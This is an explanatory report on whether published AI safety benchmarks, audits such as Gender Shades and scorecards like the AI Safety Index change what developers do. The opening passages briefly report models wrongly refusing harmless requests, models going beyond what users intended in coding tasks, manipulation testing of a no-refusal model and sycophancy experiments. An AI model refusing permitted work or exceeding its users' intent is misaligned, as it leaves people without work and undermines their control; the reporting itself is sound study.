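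System cards have changed more clearly. OpenAI published one for an August update to GPT-5.6, and the card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated list of corrections, including revised scores on a health test. Both practices make it easier to match results to versions of a model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for prompt injection, the kind of shared test that the AI Index tables showed to be missing. It also tested how well a version of the model without refusals could run online influence campaigns. That version scored in the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

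*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, says that Anthropic added a safeguard that weakens the model on some advanced tasks but did not explicitly tell users. It also says that the card understates how serious some declines in safety were, and it finds similar weaknesses in cards from OpenAI and Google.

Companies do publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than the previous version but also wrongly refused more harmless ones. It also said that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on a broad test of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI disclosed near the top of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that its new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. It released them anyway, with safeguards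 it considered sufficient.

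## What benchmark builders and users say they do

A company can publish safety scores without anyone there acting on them. To find out how people use benchmarks, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build them, work with them or buy AI models. Most of the interview studies are small, and they rely on people to describe their own behaviour accurately.

### Practitioners who compare models

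In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked 19 people in the United States how benchmarks affect their decisions. They recruited participants through professional contacts, recommendations and social media posts, and interviewed them over Zoom in September 2024. Eight participants worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The group included a nurse, a venture capitalist and several engineers.

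All 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, even though Hardy and colleagues had deliberately recruited some people who had decided against using benchmarks in their daily work. Few treated a score as enough to decide whether to use or release a model. The paper gives no headcount for this, but its appendix counts relevant passages in the interview transcripts. Eighteen passages concern comparing two models, and three concern deciding whether to use a model for a particular purpose, though one person could account for several passages.

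Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A bad score could end a project, while a good one usually led to more testing. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product or cancel a launch because of a benchmark. But a research scientist who built safety-related tests for a company described colleagues working late to find out why scores had dropped, then trying to swap in another version of the model before release. The scientist didn't say whether those scores were for safety.

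If managers and customers use safety scores only to rule out the worst models, developers near the bottom have a strong reason to improve, but other developers have little. That would still be useful, but it would fall well short of getting all developers to compete on safety.

The people working on products and policy found public benchmarks particularly unsuitable for safety decisions. A policy researcher said that it was feasible to compare the risks of two models but much harder to judge how risky a single model is, because people will use it in ways the test doesn't cover. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions poorly predicted how models perform in clinics. The research scientist's company defined safety by its own policy, so public tests didn't fit.

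The same scientist refused to give colleagues a single final score, partly because of Goodhart's law and partly because one measure often improves as another gets worse. "It drives a lot of the developers nuts," he said. His account supports one assumption of the counterbalance argument, that developers will work towards a number if they have one, but it also suggests that a careful tester may not want to provide it.

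Scores matter more in academic research. One team leader told Hardy and colleagues that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. A PhD student said that releasing a public dataset draws technical people to a problem. A safety benchmark could do the same, but another student complained that conferences tend to reject papers that offer only a new benchmark.

The pressure to compare against the best models also varies between fields. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited mainly through the University of Waterloo in Canada. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect such comparisons. Those who studied privacy, computer systems or how people use computers reported no such pressure. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and seven wanted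 leaderboards to show cost. A few asked for hallucination rates or tests of resistance to attack.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide. This seems less universal from their own tally, in which five had known little or nothing about leaderboards and only three described using one to narrow their choices.

### People who build safety benchmarks

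Some people who build safety benchmarks don't know whether their work has any effect. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five builders of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and they had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

The builders hoped their tests would guide progress, allow comparisons between companies and hold developers to account. But they were unsure whether anyone used the tests in these ways, or at all. One put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether developers adopted it. Another thought companies often publish safety benchmarks for publicity, since a bad score has no clear consequences.

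The builders in industry made their own safety decisions using red-teaming, usage records and user feedback, not published benchmarks. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to Li and colleagues, these internal tests informed important decisions, and the companies kept updating them. If so, safety measurement does affect what some companies do, but through internal tests rather than published benchmarks.

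Public tests also go out of date. One builder gives each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expects models to learn any prompt soon after he publishes it. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. The builder who had heard nothing about adoption had meant to maintain the test but lost motivation. This could become a cycle in which builders stop updating tests that developers ignore, and developers ignore those tests because they are old.

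Five interviews are weak evidence of how common any of this is. If only 55% of all builders were unsure whether anyone used their tests, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that five picked at random would all be unsure. Li and colleagues instead found participants through their own contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that people may describe their work flatteringly. They identify employers only as industry or academia, so the four industry builders may not work for companies that train leading models.

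A builder's uncertainty about whether anyone uses a test is also weak evidence that nobody does, because a company can download a public benchmark and run it without telling anyone. Some developers do use outside tests. Anthropic, for example, has reported results on an external benchmark for prompt injection. The interviews are better evidence that some companies make safety decisions without published benchmarks, a finding Hardy and colleagues also reported with different participants.

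### Companies that buy and deploy models

Safety ratings could still influence developers if customers looked at them, but many customers seem to trust their own tests more than any published score. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or piloted AI agents, and surveyed people who had built 86 such systems. The teams tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best on their task. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal benchmark, not even their own, and relied on expert opinion or on comparing versions in tests with real users.

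These teams dealt with security mainly by limiting what the agent could do. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A company that controls risk this way has less need for a safer model and so less reason to check safety scores.

Some companies may not have the means to judge a model update. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products and found that 17 had low confidence that a model update would improve their product. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating it.

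The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, but not China, which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively reducing. The table shows some of the 2025 answers, as Stanford HAI reports them.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Breaking regulations | 63% | 53% |
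| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| Unfairness | 30% | 22% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Businesses focus most on failures that would hurt them directly. Effort on inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points in a year, while effort on unfairness fell by seven. This makes it more plausible that customer demand led to the fall in Google's hallucination rates. By contrast, customers give developers little reason to work on national security risks.

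The survey results Stanford HAI reports don't cover whether safety scores affect the choice of model. The closest 2026 survey is Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which asked 3,003 American business decision makers in July what mattered when they kept or changed AI platforms. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy and quality very important, 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling, 73% of legal and compliance requirements, and 52% of total cost.

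The factors that Morning Consult names don't include safety scores or the harm that a model could do to people outside the company. "Security" here mostly means protecting the company's own data. But buyers have some power, since 36% of the largest companies said they might replace a main AI platform within a year. Buyers' concern with compliance also suggests that safety scores would matter more to them if regulators wrote those scores into rules.

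Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at large companies. Those using Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis cited rapid gains in capability. Wang, Kahl and Xu's investment firm owns a stake in OpenAI and their sample was not random, so the survey deserves little weight, although this finding favours one of OpenAI's rivals.

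### Experiments on showing safety information

Surveys can't show how buyers would react to comparable safety scores, because buyers rarely see any. An experiment could, but there are few, and the closest ones test something slightly different.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed the model card, argued that standard cards would let users make informed comparisons between models. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues tested whether better cards attract users. In November 2022 one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The group compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

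| Batch | Models given new cards | Change in their downloads | Change for the comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within the three weeks after both batches, and the comparison models were exposed to it too. The second batch was also so small that a few models becoming popular for other reasons could explain much of the rise.

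Even if the effect is real, the experiment doesn't show that safety information changes which models people choose. The new cards were general documentation, including how to use each model, and had no safety ratings. People may have preferred models that came with instructions. The result gives developers a reason to write a card, but it doesn't show that a poor safety score would drive users away. Hugging Face could test that by showing safety scores to a random half of its visitors and comparing which models each half downloads.

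Other experiments have tested labels on members of the public, with mixed results. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels vouching for an AI system raised users' trust in one experiment. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites another experiment in which certification labels had no effect. One proposed explanation is that a label helps only when people don't already trust the system. Even when a label raises trust in a system, people can still pick a cheaper one.

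People seem willing to pay for information about risks to themselves. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 participants used a simulated online shop that offered AI personalisation, with a risk that their data would leak. They then said how much they would pay for a label showing whether future AI systems handled data safely, knowing that their answers could cost them real money. On average they offered at least the theoretically optimal amount. However, the label was perfectly accurate, which no safety benchmark is, and it concerned the buyer's own data.

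A clear warning may not be enough to protect the people who read it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat users' actions as justified. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a banner, one version of which warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Participants couldn't switch to another chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a warning would make users choose a different model.

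## Before-and-after studies of public naming: facial analysis software

Facial analysis software is the clearest case in AI of products changing after their harm scores were published. In 2018 two researchers named three companies and published their products' error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin. A retest that August found far fewer errors in all three companies' products. Unlike the interviews and surveys, this evidence comes from testing the products before and after publication.

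### The Gender Shades audit

Several companies sell software that classifies the face in a photograph as male or female. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested the versions sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service owned by Megvii, for their paper *Gender Shades* (2018). None of the three companies' documentation included results on existing benchmarks for this task.

Those benchmarks would have been a poor guide anyway, because 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where many members are women. A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest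 types as lighter skin and the rest as darker. About 270 of the faces belonged to darker-skinned women, the smallest of the four groups by gender and skin type.

Official portraits are an easy test because people face the camera in steady light. The three products classified 88% to 94% of all faces correctly, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors.

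Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have produced this result, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's software made errors there only on photographs of darker-skinned women.

### Notice to the companies and the retest

The researchers followed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 (22 December according to the project's website), they sent the three companies the paper with the names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018.

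IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. The table shows error rates, with some of the 2018 figures calculated from the published changes.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
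|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

Overall error rates at the three named companies fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The number of darker-skinned women Microsoft misclassified fell from about 56 to about four. Darker-skinned women were still the group with the most errors at every company, as Buolamwini (2019) told the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*. She added that even a gap of a few points affects many people when companies apply the software to millions of faces.

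Biometric Update's *IBM plans massive data set to improve facial recognition* reported IBM's claim that its error rate had fallen nearly ten-fold. That fits IBM's own replica of the test, on which the company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. But IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer for which the software detected a face, and found that the error rate had only halved.

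### How much of the change came from naming

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so their August 2018 results don't show whether they had improved, and the two companies can't serve as a comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini say they can draw no conclusion about how fast either company was improving.

The named companies probably improved more than Amazon and Kairos. The smallest improvement for darker-skinned women among the named companies was IBM's 17.7 points. To have improved as much, Amazon must have started with an error rate of about 49%, which is close to chance, and Kairos with one of about 40%. Both would then have been worse in 2017 than any of the three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, which is possible but seems unlikely.

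It is harder to say whether they improved more because of the naming. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos as a comparison company because it had engaged publicly with *Gender Shades*, so the study had already reached one of the two companies meant to show what happens without it. They picked the other, Amazon, because it was promoting its software to police forces, for which campaigners were already criticising it. Amazon still had the highest error rate of the five companies, which suggests that general criticism does less to make companies improve than a score that can be compared with a rival's.

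IBM's account of the timing is the biggest problem for the claim that publication caused the changes. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, says the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months. He says the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though IBM did address Buolamwini's questions and her benchmark directly. If so, IBM began the work around the middle of 2017, months before the researchers sent it the results. A company has an obvious motive to say that it was already fixing a problem. But if IBM had started only after receiving the results, it would have had about two months to collect the half a million images it says it used and train a new model on them, which is very little time.

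The evidence that public naming had an effect is stronger for Microsoft and Face++, which took about six months to release new versions. However, Microsoft told Buolamwini that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page. Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018. It released its new version one day after Microsoft, which could be a coincidence or a sign that each was watching the other. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once creates this kind of pressure, because none wants to be the one that hasn't fixed the problem.

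Ordinary upgrades could also have produced much of the improvement. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 93% at Microsoft, 88% at Face++ and 51% at IBM, while the error rate for all faces fell by 92%, 84% and 64%. Darker-skinned women saw the largest drop in percentage points, but their share of the errors hardly changed at Microsoft and rose at IBM, which could happen if the companies had improved their software for everyone. At Face++ their share fell from about three-quarters to just over half, which looks more like the result of work aimed at that group.

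Some later evidence counts against this explanation. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), researchers trained their own classifier and found a gap similar to the one in the 2017 products. Closing the gap therefore seems to take deliberate work, such as collecting more varied photographs. IBM and Microsoft both publicly credited better training data for their gains.

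Regulation explains little of the change in 2018. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, after the retest, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned of biased outcomes and called for action in December 2018. Press coverage came early enough to matter, but much of it was about *Gender Shades*, so it was part of how the naming worked. Without that coverage, the same scores might have had much less effect.

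The retest is good evidence that companies took the second of the four steps of changed priorities, training a product to improve its score, and weaker evidence that they took the third, moving resources. IBM assembled a new set of training images, and Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, but neither company published how many people it had moved to the work.

This harm was also unusually convenient for the companies to reduce, because misclassifying a woman's face is an accuracy error and every correction raised the overall score that customers care about. *Gender Shades* is therefore weak evidence about harms whose reduction makes a product less useful, such as when stricter refusals make a chat model less helpful.

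### Other tasks and later tests

The multi-task model of incentives predicts that companies will improve what an audit measures and neglect similar problems that it doesn't. Results on other facial analysis tasks mostly fit that prediction. *Gender Shades* had not tested emotion detection, for example, and in November 2018, three months after the retest, emotion detection tools from Face++ and Microsoft allegedly rated Black faces as showing negative emotions more often than white ones, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 454*.

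In 2020 Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and three other researchers tested several commercial services on CelebSET, a new collection of celebrity photographs, using a wider range of tasks than the earlier audits. The gaps between groups were smaller for guessing sex, the task those audits had made public, and large for other tasks. Some of the gaps may be due to task difficulty, since guessing someone's age, for example, is harder than choosing between two labels. But this is the pattern we would expect if companies had worked mainly on the published score.

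Civil liberties groups worry most about face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on this task. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, so this error is more serious than the one *Gender Shades* measured, and the companies' improvements in 2018 did not necessarily affect it.

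Later tests of the same companies give a mixed picture:

- **Accuracy on matching.** Amazon and Face++ each scored above 97.3% on two kinds of face matching in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021). The researchers still found a gap in favour of men in one comparison, with the odds of a correct answer 1.76 times as high.
- **Altered photographs.** For *Two-Face* (2021), researchers changed the images before submitting them. Amazon and Face++ had their largest gaps between groups on photographs made to resemble newsprint, while Microsoft showed no gap in guessing sex on one of the sets of faces.
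- **Groups that nobody had scored.** In a test of Amazon's software for *My Kind of Woman* (2024), Black faces were at less of a disadvantage, but the software scored 100% on women whose faces the researchers classed as attractive and 89% on those they classed as unattractive. Asian women in the second group fared particularly badly.

The last result suggests that Amazon's software improved on Black women's faces after Raji and Buolamwini named the company in January 2019. That would make Amazon a second case of naming followed by change, but the 2024 test used different photographs, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

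Goodhart's law is another reason for caution about the original benchmark. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photographs with any company before the retest, but the published paper contained enough information for others to rebuild the set, and IBM had made its own replica. The researchers who trained their own classifier in 2021 thought companies might since have trained their software on the parliamentary photographs. If so, good scores on those faces would be weak evidence of how well the software works on other people.

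Trying to improve the score also created a privacy problem that the score didn't measure. To make its software work better on more kinds of people, IBM built a large dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The people pictured had never agreed to be part of a facial recognition dataset.

The companies made their largest decisions in June 2020, during racial justice protests in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. *Gender Shades* probably contributed, since campaigners had cited it in letters to companies and officials. But it had been published more than two years earlier, and the protests are a much more obvious trigger than any error rate. By then the three companies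 also faced objections that better scores would not resolve, since police can misuse software that is equally accurate for everyone.

### When audits lead to change

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because few audits have had such visible results. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultants. They found that only some audits led to changes such as a redesigned product or a new rule, and that the effect of academic audits was often unclear. Academic researchers mostly aimed to publish a paper and rarely demanded action on the findings.

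Audits had more effect when they named a specific target, made specific demands and reached the press, campaigners or regulators. Who carried out the audit and whether it came before or after a product's release mattered less. For example, the recruitment software company HireVue commissioned an audit of its own hiring tool, but critics considered the audit too general to support any particular demand. HireVue did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

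Birhane and colleagues found that journalists' audits had the most impact. After investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup, the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements. Campaign groups and lawyers also succeeded, often through the courts. The British government abandoned an algorithm for sorting visa applications after the legal non-profit Foxglove sued.

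This comparison probably exaggerates journalists' advantage. Birhane and colleagues searched systematically for academic audits, but for journalism they looked at two of the most prominent outlets, whose successes are well known. A systematic search of newspapers would have turned up many investigations that changed nothing. Birhane and colleagues also used a broad definition of impact that included media coverage, and they relied on auditors' own reports and news stories, which are more likely to mention a change than the lack of one.

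Other cases show that a formal benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for change. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's image-cropping software often favoured white faces over Black ones, and began posting their own experiments. Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the software for most image previews. In the Netherlands, outside auditors found that an algorithm used by the student finance agency indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The agency had given them its data, access that auditors of commercial products seldom get. According to the same paper, most audits are internal, so the public may never hear of some changes that followed a bad result.

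Legal requirements can make audits routine, but they don't guarantee useful measurements. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examined the resulting reports and found that auditors used inconsistent methods and differed widely in how closely they examined the platforms' AI systems. *Gender Shades*, by contrast, had given every company's software the same task on the same photographs, which made it possible to rank the companies and to see a year later which had improved.

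## Repeated company scorecards and safety leaderboards, 2023 to 2026

Researchers tested facial analysis software, published the scores, and tested it again a year later. Some scorecards for AI developers have now appeared three or four times, so readers can follow a company for several years and see what it did after a bad mark. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much a developer discloses, and the AI Safety Index grades its safety practices. Other rankings compare individual models, often by how well their safeguards resist misuse.

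### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that other products are built on. Researchers from Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. One of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, said they hoped comparing companies with their competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

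The index has 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's main model, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern the data, labour and computing power behind the model, 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. Two researchers mark each answer separately, and the company can then dispute its marks or add information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average in 2025.

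Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. IBM earned the point for the question on risk evaluation by publishing its model's scores on seven kinds of harm, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.87. A company with much worse scores could have earned the same point by publishing them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked each company to submit a report answering all 100 questions, and 14 companies did. On average, each report made new information public on 16.6 questions. New information accounted for about half the points of three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Some of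 it took little effort to provide, such as a statement that the company didn't use human labour to create training data. But the companies published it because the researchers had asked, so the index changed what outsiders could find out.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had also changed the test. Stanford HAI describes the fall as a decline in transparency, but only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were altered versions of old ones. Several questions became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

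The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. The nine companies that were scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about six points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. Of these nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other seven all lost points. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18.

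Some companies also stopped cooperating. Only seven submitted reports in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports on the other six with help from an AI agent. The seven that submitted reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Much of this gap arises because companies can disclose information that outsiders can't find. The companies that took part may also be more open in general. On six questions that depend on public material, such as a change log, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

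Five of the largest developers have scores for all three years:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |

These companies averaged 38 in both 2023 and 2025. The combined gains of Amazon and Anthropic matched the combined losses of Meta and OpenAI to within a few points. Ranking high in the first edition evidently did not give Meta and OpenAI enough reason to keep their scores up. Stricter marking does not fully explain their losses, because both companies stopped publishing some information that they had published before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta described the behaviour it wanted from Llama 2 in detail but released no technical report for Llama 4.

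### Why some companies raised their transparency scores

Wan and colleagues argue that the index improved the behaviour of AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM. The evidence for IBM is good. Almost all its answers copy the format of the sample answers that the researchers sent out, so its staff were evidently writing for the index. IBM also disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million to build, and only one other company gave such a figure. IBM probably would not have published so much in that form without the index.

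IBM also had a commercial reason to do well. It sells AI to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. Its advertising includes the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust". The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the prediction that a published score influences a company when its customers see the score and care about it. It also suggests that the same score may have little influence on a company whose customers choose a chatbot for its answers.

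The five large developers in the table ranked between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a very good one. Hardy and colleagues similarly found that bad scores influence people more than good ones.

Companies can also refuse to take part, as Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and others did in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers scored some of the companies that refused and left out others, so refusing sometimes spared a company a low score.

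Companies' disclosure has improved, but only partly on safety. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Disclosure about security did improve. An earlier review had found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Eight companies now describe how they prevent theft of their models, and Wan and colleagues say that the index led some of them to do so, though this doesn't show that the companies strengthened their security.

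### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their conduct as well as their openness. This is the fourth edition, after those of November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The first covered six companies and the latest covers nine.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing. They use public documents, news reports and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The panel includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha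 Revanur, the founder of a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, and then across the six areas.

The table compares the two most recent editions. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
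| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The panel's verdict has changed little. After the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent but that no major company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI. The December *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that companies' commitment to safety still lagged far behind their ambitions for capability. It stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, so the grades left out four new flagship models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Between the December edition and the next, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same.

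Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 is so close to the boundary that the institute calls it a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and on military use of AI. Both concern harms or possible harms, so they could lower a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed. The panel also gained a member. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed or whether one harsh grader changed a result.

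Some indicators reflect the institute's own views about what companies should do. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still test its models carefully. Other criteria are difficult to meet for developers that let anyone download their models. For example, one is whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is much harder once the customer has a copy.

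Grades for American and Chinese companies are also hard to compare because American companies often make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies face more binding rules, including security assessments before release and fines of up to 5% of turnover. The Future of Life Institute gives its panel a summary of these rules and acknowledges that they may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer promises. A low grade for publishing no safety framework may therefore reflect the legal system as much as the company. The legal difference excuses only part of the gap, because China had no binding national rule that explicitly covered the most severe risks from advanced models. The panel also criticised Z.ai for leaving its plans for those risks entirely to government guidance.

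### What companies did after low grades

Meta made the clearest improvement, moving from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. It published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, and it carried out more internal and external evaluations. The index rewards such changes, and Meta's earlier D may have prompted them, but other explanations are at least as good. The panel linked the company's new attitude towards severe risks to a change in its leadership. Deadlines under American and European laws were also approaching, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI updated their frameworks too, although their grades were stable or falling.

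The same difficulty affects the spread of frameworks across the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. The companies' grades may have contributed to this increase, but many developers had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers arrived in 2025.

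Disclosures made in the institute's own survey are more clearly a response to the scorecard, because companies make them in answer to its questions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblower protection policies, but Meta and Google DeepMind have shared details in the survey or published related arrangements, such as an anonymous hotline. However, the panel found that the conduct of several companies did not match their policies.

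Criticism has had less effect on the contents of safety frameworks. The panel wants companies to state in numbers which test results would trigger stronger safeguards. Few do, and the institute says this weakness has persisted since earlier editions. The panel gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B−, but criticised it for weakening its commitment to pause, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done. The frameworks also leave managers a lot of freedom, and OpenAI's leadership, for instance, can override the company's safety advisory group. If the grades put much pressure on companies, more of them would probably have set numerical thresholds after experts had raised the problem several times.

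xAI moved in the opposite direction. It released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, the month in which the institute published its second edition. It received a D that December and an F the following July. It also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. A poor grade can make a company less willing to cooperate with the people who gave it, although xAI may have had unrelated reasons. The panel found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

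### Ranking models by the strength of their safeguards

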